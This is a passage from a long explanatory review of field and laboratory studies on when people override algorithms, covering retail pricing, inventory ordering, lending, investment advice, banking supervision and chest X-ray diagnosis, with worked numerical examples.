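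The figure also uses a different base from the car-parts figure, which measures the buyers' results against the tool's. Measured that way, the difference between 1 euro and 3.37 euros would be a 70% loss from overriding.

The ranking was informative even within this group of poor overrides. The absolute gain in profit from blocking was 58% smaller for the better-ranked half than for the worse-ranked half. Prices also varied more between countries once Zalando blocked the overrides, as one would expect if uniform discounts were part of the problem.

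#### Blocking every override

Zalando next blocked all overrides for a random selection of its whole range. The 13-day experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Managers had overridden the algorithm for about 7% of product-country combinations. On those items, blocking raised prices by 14% and cut revenue by 38%. The estimated effect on profit was negative but not statistically significant. Across the whole range, neither revenue nor profit changed significantly.

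The average again hid a difference between good and bad overrides. Blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise profit, but the effect was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues attributed this to the smaller number of items.

The effect on profit was 43 percentage points lower in the better-ranked half than in the worse-ranked half. The effect in the better half was negative, so the estimated gain in the worse half must have been less than 43%. All the items in the worse half would have qualified for the earlier experiment, where the gain was 237%. The second experiment therefore supports the ranking but gives little reason to expect another gain as large as the first.

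When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices on the affected items rose, but average prices across the whole range fell slightly. The researchers think the algorithm was balancing the overall price level. If so, an override can also change the prices of products that no manager overrode.

#### What two weeks can't show

A manager who discounts a coat may be trying to clear stock before it goes out of fashion, and a two-week experiment is biased toward the algorithm if the algorithm's price leaves that stock unsold. Suppose Zalando has 100 coats. With the manager's discount, all of them sell at a profit of 5 euros each, for a total of 500 euros. At the algorithm's price, 35 sell at a profit of 30 euros each, for a total of 1,050 euros, but 65 coats are still in stock when the experiment ends.

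| | Profit in two weeks | Coats left | Total if each later earns 10 euros | Total if each later loses 10 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's discount | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Algorithm's price | 1,050 | 65 | 1,700 | 400 |

In both cases, the experiment would record a gain of 550 euros from blocking the override, even though the override was the better decision in the second.

A two-week average also shows little about rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe unsupervised algorithms that priced a textbook at 23 million dollars and thousands of other products at a penny. Zalando's algorithm limits the size of a discount and how much a price can change in a week, which makes such failures less likely. But these limits can also prevent a large discount that a product needs, and Huelden and colleagues suggest that some of the profitable overrides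 exceeded these limits.

#### Newer tests during sales campaigns

Zalando has since built a separate algorithm for sales campaigns such as Black Friday, when prices change daily or faster. Before that, staff manually adjusted discounts from the existing system. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, compared the two methods in 23 tests of 4 to 10 days each, across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024.

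The new algorithm earned about 6% more profit (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 11%), with no significant change in revenue. It forecasts daily sales with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It then chooses the discount $d$ that maximizes

$$\text{long-term profit}(d) + \alpha \times \text{revenue}(d)$$

Long-term profit includes an estimate of what unsold stock will earn later, so the algorithm accounts for the trade-off in the coat example. However, the tests measured profit only over a few days.

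The new method also had better forecasts and a different objective, so the 6% isn't the effect of removing overrides alone. Zalando also kept staff in the process to choose $\alpha$, which determines how much future profit to give up for revenue now, and to step in when something unusual happens.

### Changing forecasts and store orders

Many companies let planners change computer-generated demand forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At one company, planners changed 91% of the forecasts. The algorithms were mostly simple. An earlier version of the work, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes the usual starting point as a univariate statistical method, which extrapolates from a product's own past sales.

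Planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias toward optimism.

A little arithmetic shows how much harm the small changes could do. Suppose the computer forecasts $f$ units, the planner changes this by $a$, and customers want $y$. The change reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and

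$$|a| < 2\,|y-f|$$

If the forecast is 100 and demand is 110, raising the forecast to 105 halves the error from 10 to 5. Raising it to 125 overshoots and increases the error to 15, while lowering it to 98 increases the error to 12. A change can never increase the error by more than its own size, so the main drawback of many small changes may be the time they take the planner.

That fits the practical advice in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007). Fildes and Goodwin found evidence that planners at four supply-chain companies adjusted forecasts excessively, and asked whether they would lose any accuracy by making half as many changes. But a company that discouraged all overrides would also lose the large ones, which helped most.

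Later evidence is less favorable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products, although results varied between datasets. These studies measured accuracy rather than profit. Planners may also have less to correct when machine-learning forecasts already include planned promotions.

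Store managers override ordering systems for reasons that wouldn't show up in a comparison of orders with demand. In the supermarket chain that Van Donselaar and colleagues studied, managers moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They seemed to be allowing for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the ordering system ignored. The researchers used these changes to build a system that spread the work more evenly than the managers did. Because the researchers didn't block any changes at random, their results suggest that the overrides had value but don't measure it directly.

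Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, tested recommendations rather than overrides, in a field experiment with a chain that introduced an ordering tool in some of its stores. Stores with the tool reordered earlier and in smaller amounts. Their service levels, which measure how reliably a store can meet demand from its stock, improved by 2.9% without additional inventory, and managers spent less time on orders each day. The experiment doesn't show whether the stores would have done even better if managers had been required to follow the recommendations.

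### Alibaba makes the orders binding

Buyers at Tmall, Alibaba's online mall, had traditionally received recommendations from algorithms and were free to ignore them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, describe a new system Alibaba tried, in which the algorithm's order is final. The comparison with human buyers ran from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

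The algorithms ran out of stock less often than the buyers while also holding less inventory. Normally, a company that holds less inventory runs out more often. The buyers did worse on both measures partly because they panicked during Covid-19 lockdowns and placed very large orders, which suppliers took longer to fill.

Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of an order twice the normal size that takes 30% longer to arrive and has a 20% lower fill rate (the share of the order that the supplier delivers). Suppose a product sells 10 units a day and has 100 units left. A normal order of 100 arrives in full after 10 days. A worried buyer orders 200 instead, and 160 arrive after 13 days. The product is out of stock for three days, and then the warehouse has a surplus, with 160 units instead of the 70 that would be left from the normal order by then.

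When many buyers do this, suppliers see a surge in orders much larger than the change in customer demand, which operations researchers call the *bullwhip effect*. Alibaba's algorithms used reinforcement learning, which finds a good ordering policy by trial and error. The more advanced version also learned how suppliers respond to large orders, so its training discouraged placing them during a lockdown.

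The researchers estimated that, for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the simpler algorithm could add $19 million a year to Alibaba's profit (about 0.5% of yearly sales) and the more advanced one $31 million (about 0.8%).

The trial does not isolate the system effect of discretion, because Alibaba changed both the algorithm and buyers' right to override it. Some of the gain may come from better recommendations that buyers would have accepted. The algorithms also did best on slow-moving goods. A single buyer had been responsible for sometimes thousands of products, many of which rarely sold, and could give each one little attention. By the end of the study, algorithms replenished more than half of Tmall's products, and each buyer managed about 70% fewer products than before. Buyers still managed the top sellers and relations with suppliers.

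At the time, Xin thought that algorithms alone could not manage products with frequent promotions. Xie, Hao and colleagues report in *DeepStock* (2026) that by October 2025, a newer algorithm that accounts for upcoming promotions managed replenishment for all the products Alibaba itself sells on Tmall. These products make up more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. In April 2025, the newer algorithm reduced the average time stock stayed on hand by one day for imported goods and two days for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out.

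Those gains are relative to a simulation of Alibaba's older algorithms, so they don't show what buyers' overrides would add today. A trial at JD.com, another Chinese online retailer, doesn't show this either. *ORPR* (2025) reports that the company tested a new ordering model against its existing algorithm for 30 days in September 2025. Managers gave priority to products with a high "automation rate", meaning that staff usually accepted the algorithm's orders. This made the two algorithms easier to compare but left out many of the products on which people most often disagree with them.

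### People, language models and an inventory formula

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for human overrides. It studied how people and large language models work with a standard ordering formula. The formula estimates demand from past sales, sets a target for total stock and orders enough to reach it. It assumes that demand follows a stable pattern and that every order arrives on time.

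The researchers first tested the formula and the language models without people, on 1,320 simulated inventory problems. They scored each result as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over, and counted any overall loss as zero. The formula alone scored 0.445, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. Gemini scored 0.538 when it received the formula's recommendation and could override it.

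Here the language model had the role that a human expert usually has. Its overrides hurt results when demand was stable and delivery times were fixed, lowering the score from 0.802 for the formula alone to 0.771. They helped when delivery times were random and some orders never arrived, raising the score from 0.154 to 0.385. The formula counted lost orders as still on their way, so it ordered too little.

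The researchers then ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played an inventory game based on real sales data. They fixed their hypotheses in advance. Each participant played up to three games, working with the algorithms in a different way in each. In two of these, the person made the final decision, so the results can be compared with those of following the same recommendations without a person.

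| Source of the recommendation | Score without a person | Score when a person decides | System effect of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.376 | 0.466 | +0.090 |
| Language model that had seen the formula's recommendation | 0.482 | 0.534 | +0.052 |

Both gains were statistically significant. People raised orders when they realized that earlier ones had been lost, reacted to sudden changes in demand that the model had missed, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as fall approached. In the third arrangement, the language model placed the orders and people could only give it written guidance every four periods. This arrangement scored 0.464, well below the result when people had the final say.

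An average gain doesn't prove that any individual benefited from working with the model. Weak players could have copied its orders and strong players ignored them, which would raise the average without anyone beating both the model and their own unaided performance. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so the researchers calculated a minimum share of people who must have gained. For each person, take the better of the model's score and the person's own score without it. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of people for whom this is at most $t$, and let $F_b(t)$ be the share who score at most $t$ when they work with the model. Then

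$$\text{share who gain} \geq \max_t\,\left[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\right]$$

If 70% of people would score at most 0.5 on the first measure without the model, but only 30% do when working with it, at least 40% must have gained. The estimated minimum share of people who gained was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. In the blazer game, though, the average person working with the model did no better than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

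Differences in attention may explain much of the contrast with Alibaba. A player in the game had one product to manage, with charts of its sales and stock, while a Tmall buyer could have thousands. Alibaba's more advanced algorithm had also learned how suppliers behave, while the formula in the game couldn't detect a lost order, which gave players an obvious mistake to correct. The game was voluntary and didn't affect grades, so it shows little about how people override algorithms when their jobs or bonuses are at stake.

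### How large the effects were

The results below are not on a common scale. In the Zalando experiments, a profit gain from blocking overrides means the overrides reduced profit. In the campaign tests and at Alibaba, the algorithm changed along with the human role.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Duration or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Buyers' overrides honored or ignored | Overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall and raised it by over 23% for growth-stage parts | 12 months |
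| Huelden and colleagues, low-ranked overrides | Overrides blocked or allowed | Blocking raised profit by 237% and cut revenue by 60% on those items | 15 days |
| Huelden and colleagues, all overrides | Overrides blocked or allowed | Blocking cut revenue by 38% on affected items, with no significant effect on profit | 13 days |
| Birr and colleagues | New algorithm or manually adjusted discounts | New algorithm raised profit by about 6% | 23 tests of 4 to 10 days |
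| Fildes and colleagues | Forecasts before and after planners' changes | Changes improved average accuracy in three of four companies | Over 60,000 forecasts |
| Liu and colleagues | Binding algorithmic orders or human buyers | Binding orders reduced both stock-outs and inventory | August 2020 to November 2021 |
| Baek and colleagues | Person with the final say or algorithm alone | People raised scores by 0.090 with the formula and 0.052 with the language model | Up to three games per person |

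## Overrides in finance: loans and investment advice

At the end of 2012, an American company that finances subprime car loans launched a system that could fully replace its underwriters, the staff who decide which loans to fund and on what terms. The company randomly assigned each application to the system or an underwriter. *Rise of the Machines*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

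Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) explain in *Human vs. Machine*, an early draft of the same study, that car dealers offer each loan to several lenders and accept the best bid. Human underwriters received a monthly commission, which gave them a reason to win loans. They offered interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower than the system did, which improves the chance of winning a loan but earns less on it. Yet 23.5% of their loans defaulted, compared with about 21.9% of the system's.

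Underwriters and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the gap was widest on complex ones. The system's profit was 20.8% higher on loans to borrowers with below-median credit scores, above-median debts relative to income and a past bankruptcy. Underwriters also faced company restrictions on lending high-risk borrowers more than 125% of the car's value. The underwriters' loans bunched just below that limit, where the system earned 24.7% more.

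The experiment compared the algorithm alone with underwriters alone. The underwriters never saw the system's recommendation, so the results don't measure overrides. Underwriters who saw the system's bid might have caught some of its mistakes, or they might have cut its interest rates to win more loans, so a team could have done better or worse than either alone. Still, the results suggest that bad overrides are likely in complicated files and in deals that benefit the underwriter more than the company.

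### A slider for credit limits

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get more room to override algorithmic advice. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit.

On November 30, 2018, the platform gave a random half of its 428 suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommended credit limit. The slider started at the recommended limit, and staff could drag it toward "Conservative" or "Aggressive" to reflect what they knew about the customer. Many suppliers required the platform's report to approve credit. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could depart from the recommendation and still have the document they needed.

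The other half could also depart from the recommendation, within limits set by their employers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving suppliers more discretion than they already had. Before it began, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average in both groups. Afterward, this gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider, or 13 points when Costello and colleagues compared suppliers serving the same customer in the same month. The platform didn't save the slider positions, so the researchers inferred the overrides from what customers owed.

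Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit toward customers with lower scores. They didn't lend more overall.

Over the next two months, the share of their customers' current debt that became up to 30 days late fell by 13% more than in the other group, and debts were less likely to end up with a collection agency. The customers' scores at Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. These gains came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media. Costello and colleagues suggest that the algorithm already had access to useful information about those customers.

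The slider made payment worse among customers with more suppliers than the median. Suppliers may have knowingly taken more risk to win business, since their total orders grew by 68% more than those of the other group. But the data give only each supplier's total orders, so it's unclear whether the extra orders came from these customers. The study also didn't measure profit, so an override that led to late payment could still have been profitable.

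The late-payment result also describes a change rather than a level. The researchers fixed each customer's weight at its share of the supplier's lending in December, then tracked how payment changed. The following example shows how this works for two suppliers who sell to the same two customers, A and B.

| | Late in December | Late in February | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
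| Customer B | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Supplier with half its lending to A | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
| Supplier with three quarters of its lending to A | 8% | 3.5% | 4.5 points |

The last supplier shows the larger improvement but ends up with more late debt. Suppliers score well on this measure by choosing customers who are about to improve. That may take private information, but customers with poor records also have more room to recover, and suppliers with the slider had moved credit toward lower-scored customers. Some of the measured gain might therefore have appeared even if the suppliers had no private information about these customers.

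The researchers hadn't registered in advance which types of customer they would compare. They later used a machine-learning method to search for the relevant groups and found similar ones. But that search was for customers whose limits the suppliers had adjusted most, not those for whom the adjustments had worked best.

### Loan officers who can reverse an AI's decision

At a lending company in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided on loans to small businesses until 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision on the AI's recommendations. It did so because a regulator had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and because it wanted to reach businesses that are harder to judge from data.

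Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The company's AI uses methods such as gradient-boosted trees and draws on over 20,000 variables. It recommends whether to approve a loan and suggests an amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and can change any of the AI's recommendations.

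The officers made large changes to the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended declining 61% of the loans in the sample, but the sample leaves out applications that the officers declined, so this figure is not an override rate. On average, officers also lent more than the AI suggested (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), at lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17).

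Chen and colleagues estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 under the AI's. As a share of the amount lent, the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points, and officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans. To find what separated good overrides from bad ones, the researchers examined the circumstances of each decision and the officers' written comments, which a language model sorted by topic.

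| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | +0.2 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.0 |
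| Officer lagged behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.7 |
| Customer officer (who prepares applications) worked in a remote area | −0.6 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for data that the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
| Decision fell around a public holiday | −0.4 |
| Decision fell in the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |

The first five rows cover what lenders call soft information, which is private information that is hard to record as data. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The next three rows cover agency problems, in which the officer's interests differ from the company's or the company can't easily check its staff. The company had a screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's progress in real time, which made it obvious who was behind.

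Chen and colleagues interpret the last four rows as signs of algorithm aversion and mental fatigue. The evidence for fatigue is fairly direct, since a tired officer has less attention to give each file, but the evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. An officer who asks to see a business license may distrust the AI, but may also have noticed something wrong. Borrowers with several lenders may simply be harder for officers to assess, as complex loans were for the car-loan underwriters.

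#### Why the average gain is uncertain

Nobody saw what the AI's terms would have earned, so the researchers had to make assumptions, and some of these favor the officers. Consider a one-year loan for which the AI recommends 100,000 yuan at 18% interest and the officer grants 150,000 at 14%. If the borrower repays in full, the interest is 21,000 yuan instead of 18,000, so the override seems to add 3,000 before funding costs. But the officer has also used another 50,000 yuan of the company's money. If the company could have lent that to someone else at 14%, following the AI would have brought in

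$$18{,}000 + 7{,}000 = 25{,}000 \text{ yuan}$$

and the override would have cost 4,000. The study charges for the extra money only at the rate at which Chinese banks lend to each other, which makes large loans look good. Differences in loan size were in fact the main source of the officers' estimated contribution.

The study also assumes that borrowers would have repaid equally well under either set of terms, although a larger loan can be harder to repay. When the AI recommended declining a loan, the researchers assumed that the money would have gone to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate, and that they would have repaid as well as the actual borrower did. The results therefore leave out any benefit from the AI avoiding people who fell behind. The results for the different circumstances held among loans with a low risk of default. But the company lost too little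 principal for the study to show how overrides affect defaults, because it pursues debts persistently, sometimes through a borrower's relatives.

### Disagreeing when the model contradicts itself

Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment on what helps loan evaluators recognize which of an algorithm's recommendations to override. The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible.

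Seeing them made evaluators' overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Evaluators got better at spotting the inconsistencies in the model's reasoning that tended to lead to helpful overrides. They rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. According to Lu, the human-algorithm team outperformed both the evaluators and the algorithm working alone, and the gains came from a small set of cases.

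Lu gave the direction of these effects in the interview but not their size, so it's hard to say how much a lender would gain. In the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, by contrast, explanations made no significant difference on average. One possible reason is that an explanation helps most when it exposes a mistake. If the reasons given for a wrong recommendation look sensible, they may only make the recommendation more convincing.

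### Paying loan officers by volume

A loan officer may have good private information and still not act on it. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a pilot program at one of the largest US commercial banks. In January 2005, the bank cut the fixed salaries of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollar amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided.

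The bank hoped officers would find new customers. Applications didn't increase, but the officers approved 31% more loans and made them 15% larger. They gave 17% of approved borrowers more than they had asked for, compared with about 3.5% among officers on a fixed salary. Defaults rose by 24%. In early 2006 the bank's risk managers recommended ending the program, and the bank went back to fixed salaries.

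On paper, the approved borrowers looked no riskier than before. But the officers gave nearly twice as much weight to outside credit scores, and their own risk ratings, which reflected interviews and other impressions, no longer had a detectable influence on approval. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were overlooking bad news that the scores didn't contain.

The bank chose the officers whose personnel records were in one of two computer systems left over from a merger. The choice wasn't random, but the two groups had been similar in 2004, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. However, the study measures the weight given to different kinds of information, not overrides of an algorithm's recommendation.

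Still, a little arithmetic shows how volume pay could suppress a good override. Let a bank gain 1,000 dollars when a borrower repays and lose 9,000 when one defaults. It should approve a loan only if the probability of default $p$ satisfies

$$1{,}000(1-p) - 9{,}000p > 0$$

which means $p$ must be below 10%. Now give the officer a bonus of 100 dollars for each approval, and let a default cost the officer 400 dollars in lost reputation. The officer gains from approving whenever

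$$100 - 400p > 0$$

or $p$ is below 25%. The algorithm puts an applicant's risk at 5% and recommends approval. The officer visits the business, finds it half empty and puts the risk at 15%. Declining would save the bank an expected 500 dollars, but the officer does better by approving. The bank's records show an officer who followed the algorithm, and its override rate goes down as its loans get worse.

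When the algorithm recommends declining, the same bonus pushes the officer toward an override. This is consistent with what happened at the Zhejiang company, where officers who lagged behind their colleagues added less profit. On July 1, 2024, the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of the loans they had approved in the past year and the other half on the number of loans. In the example, this change corresponds to a larger penalty for the officer when a loan defaults.

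Chen and colleagues found that after the change, officers' notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, while hometown ties and remote customer officers no longer had a significant effect. But peer pressure and the circumstances they linked to algorithm aversion became more harmful, and the signs of fatigue became significant. Perhaps officers who feared being blamed for defaults relied more on their own judgment, even where the AI's was better. However, the comparison covers only two halves of a year, and at around the same time the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that seeks applicants.

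The American pilot also made the bank's statistical model less reliable. Credit scores had predicted defaults well on loans handled by officers on a fixed salary, but stopped doing so for officers with a bonus. The problem mainly affected loans larger than those used to build the model. A lender that changes how it pays its officers may therefore need to test its algorithm again, even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

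### Bankers with the final say over investment advice

In investment advice, an adviser's override affects the outcome only if the client acts on it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied both the overrides and the clients' decisions at one of Germany's largest savings banks in 2021. Clients were advised on whether to invest in individual personal loans from an online lending platform. The researchers knew which loans had been repaid, so they could score every recommendation.

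In one study, a neural network trained on about a million past loans predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed 10 loans, first alone and then with the network's risk rating, and gave the final recommendation. Their recommendations moved closer to the network's after they saw the rating, but still differed 30% of the time. The bankers saw only the network's rating, not its recommendation, so some may have departed from the recommendation without knowing it.

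The bankers' final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the bankers were right in a share $r$ of these disagreements and the AI in the rest, then

$$0.30\,(2r-1) = -0.03$$

and $r$ is 45%, only a little worse than tossing a coin. With so few bankers, the result is weak evidence that overriding does no harm. A rough calculation from the reported *p*-value gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2.

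In the second step, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, both before and after receiving advice. Each had 100 euros to invest per loan, and a lottery determined whose decisions would count for real money. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

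On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions, involving a banker raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points, and the effect was stronger for riskier loans.

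More uptake can make up for somewhat worse advice. If $a$ is the share of recommendations that are right and customers follow a share $f$ of them, whether right or wrong, then the share of customers' decisions that are right is

$$fa + (1-f)(1-a)$$

If an AI's advice is right 70% of the time and customers follow it 68% of the time, 57% of their decisions are correct. If bankers' overrides reduce accuracy to 67% but raise uptake to 79%, the share of correct decisions rises to 60%. Customers would be worse off only if accuracy fell below about 62%. A bank that judged its bankers' overrides only by the quality of the advice could therefore miss most of their effect.

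The benefit depends on the advice being good, because customers would also follow bad advice more often. The higher uptake didn't seem to come from a belief that bankers and AI make a better team, since customers responded about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used an AI. In a separate online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that emotional trust in the adviser was the more likely explanation. If that's right, bankers might raise uptake just as much by passing on the AI's recommendations without reading them.

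The customers in this experiment also received the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan rather than one banker's advice, which removes much of the variation between individuals. Both this advice and the AI's were right on seven of the ten loans. A customer who meets one banker in a branch would be exposed to that banker's own mistakes.

### Pension savers and robo-advisers

Investors who receive an algorithm's advice directly can override part of it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* measured how much of the advice they follow, in a spring 2024 experiment with 400 employed South Koreans who had workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products and could earn a bonus based on performance. They then saw either a riskier recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, both leading models at the time.

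About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. If one recommendation put 40 percentage points more into risky products than the other, the people who received it would end up with about 15 points more in those products. This fits the earlier finding that people who changed their portfolios moved about halfway toward the advice on average. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

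The choice of recommendation affected how much risk people took, but not how well they were paid for it. The usual measure of the latter is the Sharpe ratio:

$$\frac{\text{expected return} - \text{return on a safe investment}}{\text{volatility}}$$

People who got the riskier advice ended up with higher expected returns and higher volatility, and the experiment detected no difference in their Sharpe ratios (expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility). For example, a portfolio expected to beat a safe investment by 4 percentage points with 8% volatility has a ratio of 0.5, as does one expected to beat it by 8 points with 16% volatility. Everyone received some advice, so the comparison can't show whether savers would have done better with none, or by following it completely.

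People who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommendation in every respect changed it as much as others did, but less of that change was toward the recommendation. Those whose first portfolios were less efficient than the recommendation changed more, yet didn't end up significantly closer to it. These are only correlations, because beliefs and first portfolios were not randomly assigned.

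Investors can also use a robo-adviser, a service that builds or manages a portfolio automatically. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi among the evidence that investors who adopt these services get better results. This evidence is more about adoption than overrides. People who choose financial technology may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their returns, a problem that Jansen and colleagues raise about research on such products. The average result for adopters also mixes trades they accepted with trades they turned down, because an investor who signs up but rejects half of the proposed trades still counts as an adopter.

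A better test would compare each rejected trade with what the investor did instead. This should be easier than in lending, because market prices show how an investment performed whether or not a small investor bought it.

### How supervisors want lenders to track overrides

American bank supervisors ask little of banks on overrides specifically. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and document their models, but doesn't mention overrides. Its closest recommendation is to compare a model's output with real outcomes, which also helps to evaluate expert judgment when the model's design relies on it.

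The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets and excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a loan officer who overrides a language model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

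Some other supervisors are much more specific. Under the rulebook of the CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, banks must document and justify each override and have someone with the right authority approve it. The risk department must review overrides by business staff before they take effect. The teams that build and test the model must find out whether its weaknesses are causing the overrides, and the bank must report overrides to its board. Staff may not ignore an approved model on the grounds that its results are commercially inconvenient, although pay based on volume tempts them to do so.

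Under a Central Bank of Bahrain rule dated April 2008, banks must identify overrides of credit ratings and track their performance separately. Lenders usually distinguish two kinds of credit override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a *low-side override* as accepting a risk that the system would reject. The opposite, often called a *high-side override*, is rejecting an applicant whom the system would accept.

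Tracking low-side overrides is straightforward, but it's easy to compare them with the wrong thing. Say that 4% of a bank's ordinary borrowers default, compared with 10% of those whom officers approved against the model's advice. If the bank gains 1,000 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 7,000 on a default, the average override still earns

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 0.1 \times 7{,}000 = 200 \text{ dollars}$$

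The bank would have earned nothing on these applicants if it had followed the model, so the overrides helped despite the higher default rate. The bank should compare the default rate with its break-even rate, which is 12.5% here.

High-side overrides, in which a loan officer rejects an applicant the model would approve, are harder to track because the bank observes repayment only on the loans it makes (the "selective labels" problem). A bank that monitors only repayment can therefore find out whether its officers are too generous, but not whether they are too cautious.

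## Overrides in healthcare: diagnosis, treatment and queues

The selective labels problem affects hospitals too. If a radiologist judges a chest X-ray clear, the patient may never get the test that would prove the radiologist wrong, and many conditions have no definitive test. Researchers therefore often score diagnoses against the judgment of a panel of experts, or use written cases with agreed answers. These scores show whether an override made a diagnosis more accurate, but not whether it helped the patient.

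### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgment. The radiologists read X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital, drawn from a pool of 324. For each condition they gave the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

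Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each condition using only the image. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, which the AI did not have. This information can change a diagnosis, because a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

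Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read every patient under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget what the AI had predicted. The last 35 read each X-ray without the AI and then again with it. Data from the two smaller groups show how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the judgments of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai. They counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. Other standards, such as using only the clear-cut cases, gave similar results.

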